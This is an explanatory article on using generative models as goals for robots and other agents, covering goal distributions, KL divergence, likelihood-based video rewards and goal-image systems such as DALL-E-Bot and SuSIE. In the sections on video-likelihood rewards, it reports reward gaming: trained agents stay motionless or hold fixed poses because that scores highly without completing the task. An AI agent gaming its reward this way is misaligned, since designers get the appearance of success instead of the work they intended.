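# Using text, image and video generators to set goals for AI agents

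## What it means to take an agent's goal from a generative model

An AI agent, such as a robot arm or a program that operates a computer, needs a goal. Engineers have mostly specified goals with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and trained the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Another approach takes the goal from a generative model, a neural network trained on large collections of text, images or video to produce similar material. Someone describes the task in words. The model, or generator, then produces an image of the finished scene, a video of the task being done or a written description of the result, and the agent tries to make the world match it.

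*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, an early robot planner of this kind. UniPi took a sentence naming the task in place of a reward function. It used that sentence and a photograph of the scene to generate a short video of a robot doing the task, and a small second network inferred the movements from the frames.

Suppose someone asks an image generator many times for "a table set for dinner". In this made-up example, 70% of the pictures show layout A, with cutlery beside a plate; 20% show layout B, with a bowl and chopsticks; and 10% show layout C, with a shared platter and no cutlery. A robot that takes its goal from this generator receives three possible layouts, each weighted by how often the generator draws it.

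### A goal as a distribution over outcomes

An outcome here means the state of the world or the course of events that an agent brings about. Robot planners usually treat a goal as a set of acceptable states, often just one, and count the robot as successful once it comes within some small distance of one of them. In *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, Conkey and Hermans (2020) argued that a probability distribution suits many robotics problems better. A robot often has to predict its goal from noisy sensors or from a model that learned in other settings, and a set can't represent how uncertain that prediction is. A distribution can, and it can still represent the usual kinds of goal, since a single goal state is a distribution with all its probability on one point and a goal set is a uniform distribution over its members. It can also weight the states unequally, for example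 by giving A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%, while a set can only list all three as acceptable.

A distribution used as a goal is called a target distribution, written p, and it can be read in two ways. Conkey and Hermans read p(x) as how sure the robot is that state x satisfies the goal. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, read p as a preference over outcomes, and their agent acts to bring the actual distribution of events as close to p as it can. The two readings can call for different behavior, and the generator's pictures don't show which one applies. Suppose p gives table layout A a probability of 70%. If that is the chance that the household wants A, and all mistakes are equally bad, the robot should lay A every evening. If it is the share of evenings on which A should appear, the robot should lay A on about seven evenings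 in ten.

The second reading is the one that a reward function has trouble expressing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a),$$

where r is the reward and d_π(s,a) records how often an agent following π finds itself in situation s and takes action a. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, point out that for any such reward some deterministic policy, one with no randomness in it, is optimal. Some goals have no deterministic solution, and for these no fixed reward picks out the right behaviour. The dinner table shows why. Give A, B and C rewards of 7, 2 and 1, and the robot lays A every evening. Give them equal rewards, and 70/20/10 becomes optimal, but so does every other mixture, including A forever. No reward that depends only on tonight's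 layout singles out the mixture.

This limit is narrower than it may sound, because Zahavy and colleagues show that an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm can solve these problems if the reward changes during training. When the goal is to match a distribution, the reward falls for whatever the agent has been doing too much, and the average of the successive policies converges on the solution. A distribution is therefore mainly a different way to state the goal, and many of the older training methods still work. Hafner and colleagues argue that distributions are the more general way to state goals, because every system produces some distribution of outcomes, while some systems are not optimal for any utility function. Maximising expected utility is then the limiting case of a very sharp target distribution.

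### Measuring how far the agent is from the target

Let q be the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually brings about. The usual measure of the gap between q and p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This quantity is the average, over the outcomes the agent produces, of the logarithm of how often the agent produces each outcome divided by how often the target calls for it. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of extra bits per outcome needed to record the agent's behaviour in a code designed for p. For the dinner table, with p at 70/20/10, it comes out as follows.

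| What the robot lays | KL(q ‖ p), in bits |
|---|---|
| A, B and C in the proportions 70/20/10 | 0 |
| Each layout a third of the time | 0.47 |
| Always A | 0.51 |
| Always B | 2.32 |
| Always C | 3.32 |
| Now and then a layout the generator never draws | infinite |

The robot that always lays the table in the most common way does slightly worse than one that picks at random, because the formula penalizes missing variety as well as unlikely outcomes. This makes sense if the goal is a pattern to match, though it would be odd if the goal were a thing to achieve.

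As the last row shows, a single outcome outside the target makes the divergence infinite, however well the agent does otherwise, because the formula divides by p, which is zero there. Reversing the order of the distributions changes the result. KL(p ‖ q) averages over the target's outcomes, so it is infinite for the always-A robot, which never produces B or C. Conkey and Hermans describe KL(q ‖ p) as mode-seeking, because minimizing it tends to settle the agent on one well-supported peak, whereas minimizing KL(p ‖ q) pushes the agent to cover everything the target includes. They switch to KL(p ‖ q) when the target rules some states out entirely.

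KL is one of a family of divergences, and the choice among them affects the agent's behaviour. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) proves that, for a class of these divergences, an agent that minimises the divergence between the states it visits and a goal distribution learns the optimal policy without maximising any reward. The proof does not cover KL(q ‖ p), which also leads the agent to seek variety in the states it visits.

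### What a generative model learns

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of generative modelling as using a collection of examples to build a model whose new examples appear to come from the same unknown distribution. Conditional models are the useful kind for setting goals. Given a prompt c, they represent a distribution p(x | c) over the texts, images or videos that go with c. In UniPi, the condition was the first camera frame and the task description, and the distribution ranged over sequences of frames that could follow.

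Most current image and video generators are diffusion models. Training begins by ruining the data. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey of video generators in robotics, give the usual recipe, in which each step shrinks the image a little and adds a little random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon.$$

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β_t sets how much of it step t adds. After enough steps, only noise remains. A network then learns to reverse this process. It receives a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise in the image, and training minimizes the squared error of the prediction.

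To draw a new picture, the sampler starts from random noise and gradually removes the noise that the network predicts. Broad structure appears first and detail later. The network also takes in the prompt during this process, and a setting called guidance strength controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce cutlery on one run and chopsticks on the next. The 70% in the example is the share of random starts that end as layout A.

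Video generators work the same way, but they produce a sequence of frames instead of one image, usually in a compressed form that a second network expands into pixels. Some use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In *EVA* (2026), a method for making generated robot videos easier to execute, the network learns to predict the direction of a straight line from a noise sample to a real video. To generate a new video, it starts from new noise and follows the directions it predicts.

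Language models draw text one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the sampler picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. After "beside the plate lies a", the word "fork" is likely and "chopstick" much less so. *DiffSampling* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, notes that training teaches a model to score text, and that generation is a by-product. A language model can therefore give the probability of a particular description directly. With an image generator, the simple way to learn that 70% of its pictures show a particular outcome is to generate many and count.

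A text generator is trained to approximate the probabilities defined by all the text that currently exists on Earth, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these models work. Actual training sets are smaller and more selective. The same idea applies to pictures and films, so image and video generators also learn from what people have recorded.

### From a picture to a movement

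A picture of a laid table contains no motor commands. Two kinds of component supply them.

A goal-conditioned policy is a controller that takes the present view and a goal, and outputs actions. Given a view of a bare table and a picture of layout A as the goal, it moves the arm toward the cutlery. An inverse dynamics model has a narrower task, which is to infer the action that leads from one video frame to a later one. Applied along a generated video of the task, it produces a list of commands. Mei and colleagues report that both have been used with generated frames.

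The details vary with the robot. *Veo-Act* (2026) pairs a general video generator with a dexterous robot hand. Its inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive frames and outputs a position for the wrist and for each joint of the hand. *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) applies the idea to robots that drive or walk through a space. The robot carries out a few of the inferred actions, takes new camera images and requests a new video, so that the plan reflects its current surroundings.

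An inverse dynamics model must be trained on recordings of a robot's movements with the actions logged, and the navigation system needed a separate model for each type of robot. Du and colleagues note that this dataset can be small and of mediocre quality, which makes it easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but it must still come from a robot. The model also cannot distinguish good videos from bad ones. In EVA's examples, coherent generated motion is decoded into smooth commands, while visual glitches come with erratic commands, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it.

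### The attraction and the difficulty

Expert demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and reward functions for messy physical tasks are hard to write by hand. Mei and colleagues give both as reasons for the interest in video generators. A generator needs only a description of the task, and people can describe a very wide range of tasks. It also draws on far more data. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Video to Control* that the web holds vast amounts of video of hands and objects, almost none of it labelled with robot actions, while labelled robot data is scarce.

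In an encouraging early test of this flexibility, Du and colleagues gave UniPi block-arranging instructions that were not in its training data. In simulation, it completed 60% of the placement tasks and 46% of those requiring a spatial relation, such as one block to the left of another, compared with 13% and 10% for the best competing methods. However, the generator had first learned from 200,000 videos of a scripted agent in the same simulated setting. In this line of work, "no demonstrations" often means only that there were none of the new task.

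The main difficulty is that a generator has learned what its data show, which may be neither possible in the agent's setting nor wanted. If the house has no platter, for example, layout C is impossible. A generated video may also break physical law. Mei and colleagues, reviewing work up to December 2025, describe videos in which someone pours a drink into a cup and the amount of liquid does not change. They also report that on unfamiliar tasks the models tend to imitate the nearest training example, and that neither larger models nor better prompts had fixed the problem. Even a video without such faults may show a movement that this particular robot cannot make, and Zheng and colleagues stress that visual accuracy and executability are separate properties.

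A generator with better physics would still not show whether anyone wants the outcome. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), a theoretical paper on agents that plan by probabilistic inference, explains that inference by itself contains no notion of reward or goals, so the designer has to supply a separate "desire distribution". Taking the goal from a generator means using a distribution fitted to data for this purpose. The 70% for layout A describes pictures of dinner tables and the people who take them, and carries no information about who is coming to dinner. In a home where everyone eats with chopsticks, a robot that reduces KL(q ‖ p) to zero lays the wrong table four evenings out of five.

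## Turning a generator's output into something an agent can pursue

A generator produces samples, and some generators can also compute how probable a given sample is. An agent can use this output in three ways. It can draw one sample and try to bring it about, as UniPi did with its generated videos. It can draw many samples and try to produce each kind of outcome as often as the generator does. Or it can act first and use the probability the generator assigns to the result as its reward.

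The right method depends on the job. One sample is enough for a single dinner if the house has everything the layout needs and nobody would object to it. Matching the generator's distribution makes sense only over many dinners, and only if someone wants the variety. A probability reward suits an agent that learns by trial and error, because it scores every attempt, including early ones that resemble none of the samples. It is also the easiest of the three to misuse, for reasons that follow from how the KL divergence is calculated.

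### Likely outcomes and varied outcomes

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log q(x) - \sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - H(q).$$

Here E_q[log p(x)] is the average log-probability, under the target, of what the agent does. H(q) is the entropy of the agent's own outcomes, which is zero if the agent always does the same thing and grows as it spreads its behavior more evenly. An agent can therefore lower the divergence by doing things that are more likely under the target or by varying its behavior more. For the dinner table, the parts are as follows, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

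| What the robot lays | E_q[log p] | H(q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| A, B and C at 70/20/10 | −0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| Each layout a third of the time | −1.423 | 1.099 | 0.324 |

Always laying A gives the highest average log-probability, so an agent that maximizes it alone will never lay B or C, although together they make up 30% of the generator's pictures. The agent will lay them only if its objective also includes the entropy term.

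Designers often give that term a weight β. The best policy chooses each layout x with probability proportional to p(x)^{1/β}. With β = 1, the robot reproduces the 70/20/10 split. With β = ½, it lays A on 91% of evenings, B on 7% and C on 2%, and as β approaches zero it lays only A.

In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley call the two aims an evidence objective, which maximizes E_q[log p], and a divergence objective, which minimizes the KL. They tried both on a target with two peaks. Under the evidence objective, the agent's predicted future narrowed to a very sharp spike at the higher peak, while under the divergence objective it matched the whole curve almost exactly. They also connect the divergence objective to what psychologists call probability matching. When one option pays off 90% of the time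 and another pays off 10% of the time, people often choose the worse one on about a tenth of their turns. This loses money in a simple, unchanging game, but they suggest that the extra exploration may help where conditions change.

Ordinary rewards fit into the same scheme. Hafner and colleagues turn a reward r(x) into a target by taking exp(r(x)) and rescaling it to sum to one. A designer can also multiply a generative model's probabilities by exp(r(x)) and rescale, which offers a way to correct the generator without retraining it. Suppose the household prefers chopsticks and the designer gives layout B a reward of 2.3. Since exp(2.3) is about 10, B's weight goes up tenfold, and the target changes from 70/20/10 to roughly 25/71/4. Someone still has to choose the size of the reward, and Hafner and colleagues present the method as theory, without experiments.

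### Reversing the order

KL(p ‖ q) is infinite for the always-A robot and high for a robot that nearly always lays A. A robot that lays A on 98% of evenings and each of the others on 1% scores 0.594 nats, about twice its score of 0.277 in the usual order, KL(q ‖ p), because KL(p ‖ q) more heavily penalizes neglecting something the target includes.

Generators themselves learn in this direction. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains that maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training data amounts to minimizing KL(data ‖ model). This objective heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something in its data, so training encourages it to keep the rare layouts. An agent that then minimizes KL(q ‖ p) has less incentive to keep them.

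Covering everything has a different problem. Conkey and Hermans gave a simulated car a goal distribution with two peaks. Plans made with the agent's distribution first drove to one peak or the other, depending on where the search started, but with the order reversed, the car stopped between them. This happened because their planner could only predict a single bell-shaped cloud of end positions, and the cloud that best covers two peaks is centered between them. That might suit a surveillance robot that has to stay near several targets, but a robot setting a dinner table would leave the cutlery halfway to where the chopsticks go.

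### Sampling, matching and scoring compared

Conkey and Hermans also compared all three procedures in a simulated experiment. The agent chose where to release a ball and how fast, but couldn't control it after that. The goal was a bell-shaped spread of resting places. Part of the floor made the ball's motion more erratic. They rolled the ball 500 times under each procedure and measured the divergence of the resting places from the goal.

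| How the agent planned | Measured KL to the goal |
|---|---|
| Minimize KL(q ‖ p) | 0.796 |
| Maximize expected log p | 2.272 |
| Draw 50 goal points and plan to each, allowing for noise | 0.770 |
| Plan to the same 50 points, ignoring noise | 1.388 |

The plan that minimized KL sent the ball close to the icy patch, where the randomness spread its resting places about as widely as the goal distribution. The plan that maximized log-probability avoided the patch and produced a tight cluster at the center. This second plan has by far the worst score in the table, but it would be the better one if the distribution represented uncertainty about a single true target, because the ball would usually stop near the most likely spot. The scores come from one simple setting with a goal that the researchers wrote by hand, so their order is more informative than their sizes.

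Sampling did as well as matching here, and the dinner table example shows why. A robot that draws a new picture every evening and sets the table as shown will produce A, B and C at 70/20/10 in the long run, without computing any entropy. If it draws once and keeps that picture forever, its divergence is 0.357 nats for A, 1.609 for B and 2.303 for C, a weighted average of 0.802. The number of draws therefore matters, as does carrying them out reliably. The planner that ignored noise had the same 50 points but missed many of them.

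A single sample may also be impossible to reach. In another of their experiments, a robot arm had to position its hand to grasp a box, and the goal distribution covered six families of hand positions. An average of about 40% of sampled positions were out of reach. When the planner used the whole distribution and tried to end in a high-density region, it reached a feasible family 96.4% of the time, without checking in advance which families were feasible. Scoring by density is useful for tasks like this, where any good grasp will do and variety isn't needed.

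Matching is harder when outcomes depend on a long chain of actions and the agent cannot simply pick one. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, handle this case with a reward that changes during training, as in the approach of Zahavy and colleagues. They reward each state s with

$$r(s) = \log p^*(s) - \log \rho_\pi(s),$$

where p* is the target and ρ_π(s) is how often the agent visits s. If the robot now lays A, B and C at 90/5/5, the rewards are −0.25 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.69 for C, so it gains by shifting toward the neglected layouts. All three rewards are zero once the proportions match.

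Lee and colleagues alternate between fitting a model to the states visited so far and training a policy on a reward computed from that model. The latest policy may favor states that earlier policies neglected, so they keep every policy and pick one at random at the start of each episode. They mostly used uniform targets because they wanted agents to explore. A generator used as p* must provide log p*(s) for the reward, but many image generators readily provide only samples.

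### Rewards from the likelihood of a video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, used a generator's probability directly. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model on recordings of expert behavior and then leaves it fixed. The log-probability of a whole video is the sum of the log-probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it, so the agent can receive a reward at every step:

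$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}.$$

The last term is an exploration bonus that stands in for the entropy in KL(q ‖ p). Escontrela and colleagues explain why it is needed with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but this never happens in practice, and typical sequences have about 600 heads.

VIPER worked without a task reward on 28 simulated tasks covering body control, Atari games and robot-arm manipulation. On the control tasks, it came close to agents trained on the true reward with full information about the simulator. On the robot-arm tasks, it beat agents trained on the true reward, which arrived too rarely to help much. It also taught one type of arm a task that the video model's training videos showed only another type performing. However, many of the "expert" videos came from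 agents that had already learned from the true reward, and the rest came from a motion planner with full access to the simulator. The results therefore show that a video model can carry a goal from one agent to another, but not that it can supply a goal nobody had specified. Escontrela and colleagues list the need for expert recordings from the same setting as a limitation.

Without the exploration bonus, the agents' behavior collapsed, and weighting the bonus and the log-probability equally gave better results. The bonus is not an entropy, though. One version rewards the agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. Lee and colleagues had argued in 2019 that such bonuses shrink to zero as everything becomes familiar. If so, an agent that trains for long enough is left with only the log-probability and drifts back toward its single most likely behavior. Task scores would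 not reveal this loss of variety, because an agent with one good way of doing a task scores as well as an agent with several.

The agents also learned behavior that scored highly under the video model without accomplishing the task. In the robot-arm recordings, neighboring frames were nearly identical, so the model gave high probability to a picture in which nothing moved, and the trained arms rarely touched anything. Using every fourth frame helped. In a variant that replaced the likelihood with a measure of prediction error, agents often settled into a fixed pose. In Pong, the experts never conceded a point, so the model had no training examples of a scoreboard showing one, and the agent's play became erratic as soon as its opponent scored. Escontrela and colleagues covered the scoreboard, which made the agent's play steadier.

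Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) noticed that a video diffusion model gives similar continuations when the recent frames look like expert behaviour and more varied ones when they look random. *Diffusion Reward* therefore replaces the likelihood with the negative entropy of the model's prediction for the next frame, which is higher when that frame is more predictable. This reward worked better than log-likelihood on expert videos of tasks the model had not seen. It improved on the best competing method by 38% across seven gripper tasks and by 35% across three tasks with a dexterous hand.

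Rewarding predictability alone can reward inaction, since a robot that does nothing is also very predictable. Huang and colleagues therefore added a novelty bonus and the task's own success signal, which they call crucial for complex tasks. The competing methods also received the success signal, so the comparison is fair, but the gains come from the combined reward. By the end of 2023, the likelihood of a video could guide learning, provided that other reward terms kept the agent moving.

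### Why the likeliest picture may be a dull one

Part of the problem is that an image model gives the density of a single picture, not the probability of an outcome. That probability is the density added up over all the pictures that show the outcome. Suppose a generator draws layout A 70% of the time, in a million equally likely variants of light, cloth and cutlery, and a bare table 0.1% of the time, always as the same picture. Each picture of A then has a probability of 0.7 in a million. The picture of the bare table has a probability of one in a thousand, over 1,400 times higher, although the generator draws layout A 700 times as often. A robot rewarded with the log-density of its camera view would do best to leave the table empty.

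Real models behave in a similar way. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that can compute exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured how many bits per color value the model needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from the same collection took 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen, took 2.389. Over a whole image, the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits. Two other types of model showed the same pattern, as did a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

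The simplicity of the unfamiliar data seems to explain much of this. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the effect is strongest when these data are simpler than the training set. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports very high likelihoods for sketches and artistic renditions that the training data barely covered.

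Diffusion models share the problem. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that looks for high-density images. It returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. On a collection of faces, the likelihood tracked the amount of information in the image with a correlation of 97%. Ordinary sampling almost never returns these images, so a generator can produce excellent pictures even when its highest-density images are useless. Even among ordinary samples, *Devil is in the Details* (2025) finds that the higher-density ones tend to be smooth, with little detail.

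*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is close to that of ordinary data, rather than whether it is high. This test caught several of the cases that had fooled the earlier models. In the dinner table example, ordinary evenings have an average log-likelihood of −0.802, while the always-A robot averages −0.357, so the test would flag the robot for being too likely.

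However, a typical likelihood is still incomplete as a goal. A robot that lays A on 77% of evenings and C on 23% also has an average log-probability of about −0.80, but it never lays B. Matching the average rules out the dullest behavior but doesn't ensure that the agent covers the whole target distribution.

### From likelihood back to a particular goal

More recent methods mostly avoid computing how likely the agent's video is. GenReward, introduced in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), returns to sampling. It generates a video of the task from a description and an image, then rewards the agent for the similarity between its own recent video and the generated one. For a second reward, it selects the generated frame that best fits the description and estimates how likely the agent is to reach that frame from its current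 state and action.

Wang and colleagues added these rewards to the simulator's existing detailed reward. The average score rose from 398 to 822 on a bin-picking task and from 154 to 814 on placing an object on a shelf. In the bin-picking test, the agent trained with Diffusion Reward grasped the puck and carried it away from its destination. The gains are large, but the agent still received the simulator's reward. The results therefore show that a generated video can add to a hand-written goal, but not how well it could replace one. The agent also inherits any flaws in the particular video it drew.

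*Dream2Reward* (2026) moves further from raw likelihood. It uses a generative model to predict what would change if the task succeeded, then compares that prediction with what actually happened. If the predicted change includes moving an object, a motionless arm gains nothing from being easy to predict.

*TOPReward* (2026) also uses a probability as the reward, but of a word instead of an image. It gives a model that handles both video and text the robot's recording, the instruction, and a statement that the recording shows the task completed. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". A word, unlike an image, has an actual probability, so this method avoids the problem of one plain picture outranking a million detailed ones. Because the generator is used as a judge, the reward is only as reliable as its judgment of whether the task is done.

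## Generating a picture of the finished task

An agent can use a single sample from an image generator as a goal image, a picture of how the scene should look when the task is done. But the objects in the picture don't match the real ones. A generated picture of a set table, for example, shows different forks and plates, at a different scale, on a different table. Early systems matched the generated objects to the real ones. Later systems had the generator edit the robot's own camera view instead.

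### Drawing a new scene

The first full system, described in *DALL-E-Bot* (Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns, 2023), dates from 2022 and used DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, with no further training. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the table from above, and a detector outlines each object. The detector's labels are often wrong, so a second model writes a caption for each object and the system keeps only the noun, reducing "a red apple on a wooden table" to "apple". The nouns become the prompt, for example "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down". Since the prompt lists only what is on the table, the generator is less likely to draw a shared platter in a house without one.

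The system also sends DALL-E 2 a mask that marks which parts of the photograph must not change. The mask covers anything the robot is not allowed to move, such as a fruit basket. It also covers the edges of the table, which keeps objects away from the border and makes their sizes more realistic. It leaves out the movable objects and also their shadows, because DALL-E 2 often put objects back in their old places to match any shadows left in the image.

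DALL-E 2 returns a batch of images. The system rejects any with the wrong number of objects or with overlapping movable objects, and requests another batch if none are left. For each remaining image, it pairs the real objects with the generated ones using CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers that are close together when the pictures show similar things. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the image with the highest total becomes the goal.

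To find where each object should go, the system rescales the real object's outline to match the drawn one, then shifts and turns it until the two line up. A knife's outline fits almost as well back to front, so the system also compares image features to line up the handles. It adjusts the spacing between objects if the drawn ones are the wrong size. A depth camera then converts the picture into positions on the table, and a suction gripper moves the objects one by one, first setting aside any that are in the way.

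Forty people of 18 nationalities rated photographs of the results from 1 to 10, based on how happy they would be if the robot had made that arrangement in their home. Each person rated five methods in three scenes, from five starting positions, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

| Method | Dining | Office | Fruit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places, no collisions | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
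| Evenly spaced in a straight line | 4.08 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| First image, no filtering | 3.87 | 6.54 | 7.45 | 5.95 |
| A new image after each object | 4.88 | 7.37 | 9.59 | 7.28 |
| Full system | 8.01 | 7.56 | 9.81 | 8.46 |

Filtering mattered most for the dining table, where it more than doubled the rating. Without it, people rated the generator's layouts slightly below a straight line of cutlery. The comparison probably overstates the value of the rejection step, because the 2.5-point difference in mean rating also reflects two other changes. The unfiltered version could not choose the best match from a batch, and when its image had too few objects, it put the remaining ones in random places.

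Filtering also changes the goal, because the robot selects pictures whose objects look like the real ones and so produces some layouts more or less often than the generator draws them. This removes many layouts that the robot couldn't carry out, but none of the checks tests whether people want the layout that remains. The ratings suggest that they usually did, at least for three small scenes in a room that wasn't their own.

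In a second experiment, ten people set a dining table the way they liked it. Kapelyukh and colleagues then removed one object at a time and had DALL-E 2 fill it in, with everything else fixed. The median distance from the nearest position the person accepted was about 5 cm for the fork and between 1 and just over 2 cm for the plate, spoon and knife. A rule that lined the object up with its neighbors missed the fork's place by 16 cm and the spoon's by 24 cm. So the generator could respond to a particular person's layout when part of it was visible, although the medians don't show how bad the worst placements were.

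The method assumes that objects lie flat and don't overlap, so it can't put a fork on a plate. It also relies on hand-designed grasps. A picture of the finished task is enough for this method because ordinary planning software can work out how to reach that state.

### Editing the robot's own view

In *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023) objected that the robot needed so much matching because DALL-E 2's pictures were too varied and too unlike the real scene. Their method, LfVoid, edits the robot's own photograph, changing only what the task should change.

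To show a clean table, LfVoid uses two descriptions, one of the table with markings on it and one with "nothing" in place of "markings". It runs the generator on both and, for the first 40 of 50 denoising steps, copies the internal maps that link words to regions of the picture from the first run into the second. Broad structure forms early, so the table and the robot stay where they were, and the markings disappear in the last ten steps. To move an object, a person also has to draw a box around its destination, and LfVoid then strengthens the link between the object's name and that area.

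An edited photograph looks enough like the camera view to serve as an example of success. Gao and colleagues made 1,024 edited photographs for each task and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the agent's recent views. The agent's reward was the classifier's confidence that its current view belonged with the edited photographs. They compared this with rewards based on images from InstructPix2Pix, a standard image editor, and on true goal images made in the simulator.

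| Source of goal images | Stain particles wiped, of 100 | Light switched | Cube pushed into place |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 1.7 | 0% | 3.3% |
| LfVoid | 21.3 | 75% | 27.9% |
| True goal images | 22.0 | 93.3% | 30.0% |

For wiping and pushing, the edited pictures were nearly as useful as true ones. But even with true pictures, the agent left most of the stain on the table, so the learning method was the larger problem. Results for the light varied widely between runs. Gao and colleagues didn't train a real robot with the reward. They checked only that it rose steadily over recordings of a real robot's successful attempts. The generator was also poor at depicting how robots move. When they asked for a picture of the arm lifting a bottle, it stretched the arm instead of bending the joints.

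InstructPix2Pix did much better after further training. In *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) trained it on 45,000 labeled recordings of robots and about 75,000 short videos of people handling objects. Each training example paired a frame and an instruction with a slightly later frame from the same video, so the editor learned to draw a subgoal image, which shows the next stage of the task rather than the finished task. They also trained a goal-conditioned policy on 60,000 robot recordings to reach nearby frames. In their system, SuSIE, the editor draws a subgoal, the policy controls the robot toward it for a fixed number of steps, and the editor draws another from the new view.

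SuSIE succeeded on 87%, 50% and 88% of attempts in three real scenes, each less familiar than the last. RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model that produces actions directly from images and instructions, succeeded on 43%, 0% and 75%, despite training on over a million robot recordings. In CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot follows five instructions in a row, SuSIE completed the first instruction 87% of the time and all five 26% of the time. The best earlier results were 69% and 6%.

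Both kinds of training data contributed. An editor trained from scratch produced poor pictures or failed to change the image at all. Leaving out the videos of people reduced the success rate from 50% to 30% in the second scene and from 88% to 80% in the third. The policy still performed well when the editor added nonexistent objects to the background, apparently because it attended mostly to the gripper and the target. But the editor had no information about what the policy could do, and Black and colleagues often found that the policy was the weaker part.

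### The finished task or the next step

Black and colleagues tested whether a picture of the finished task would guide a robot better than a series of pictures of the next few seconds. They gave a similar policy a real photograph of the completed task. The photograph had no drawing errors, and the policy didn't have to interpret any language.

| Setting | Real photograph of the end | SuSIE's generated subgoals |
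|---|---|---|
| First scene (familiar) | 83% | 87% |
| Second scene (plastic bell pepper) | 5% | 50% |
| Third scene (new table and objects) | 78% | 88% |
| Simulated tasks in CALVIN | 66% | 95% |

Most of the real-world advantage of subgoal images came from the bell pepper, which was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. A subgoal image shows where the fingers should go, which a photograph of the pepper in a bowl can't do. Photographs of the finished task did better on a few tasks, including putting an eggplant in a pot (100% against 70%), so subgoal images aren't always worth generating.

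In DALL-E-Bot's study, the version that drew a new image after placing each object was rated 4.88 at the dining table, compared with 8.01 for the version that drew one image of the finished arrangement. Thin cutlery sometimes slipped, and each later picture had to fit around the mistake. The lower-rated version also skipped the check on the number of objects, so redrawing wasn't the only difference between the two. Still, the two results are consistent. Subgoals help when the hard part is a movement that the final picture leaves out, and they help much less when the robot already has reliable grasps and only needs to know where things go.

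Short-term goal images also make the final goal harder to inspect. An image of the whole task's goal shows one possible finished scene, which a person can reject before the robot moves. SuSIE's editor only draws the scene a few seconds ahead, so the finished scene depends on where the successive images lead. Errors can also add up. If each image had a 95% chance of being right and the robot could never recover from a wrong one, ten images would all be right only about 60% of the time. Generating each new image from the current view gives the robot a chance to recover, and later systems rely on this heavily.

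### Subgoal images in π0.7

In April 2026, the company Physical Intelligence announced a robot model that includes a much larger version of SuSIE's design. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a policy with about 5 billion parameters that takes camera images, text and, optionally, subgoal images. A second model or a person first breaks a task such as "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as "open the fridge door". That instruction doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, but the subgoal images can show this.

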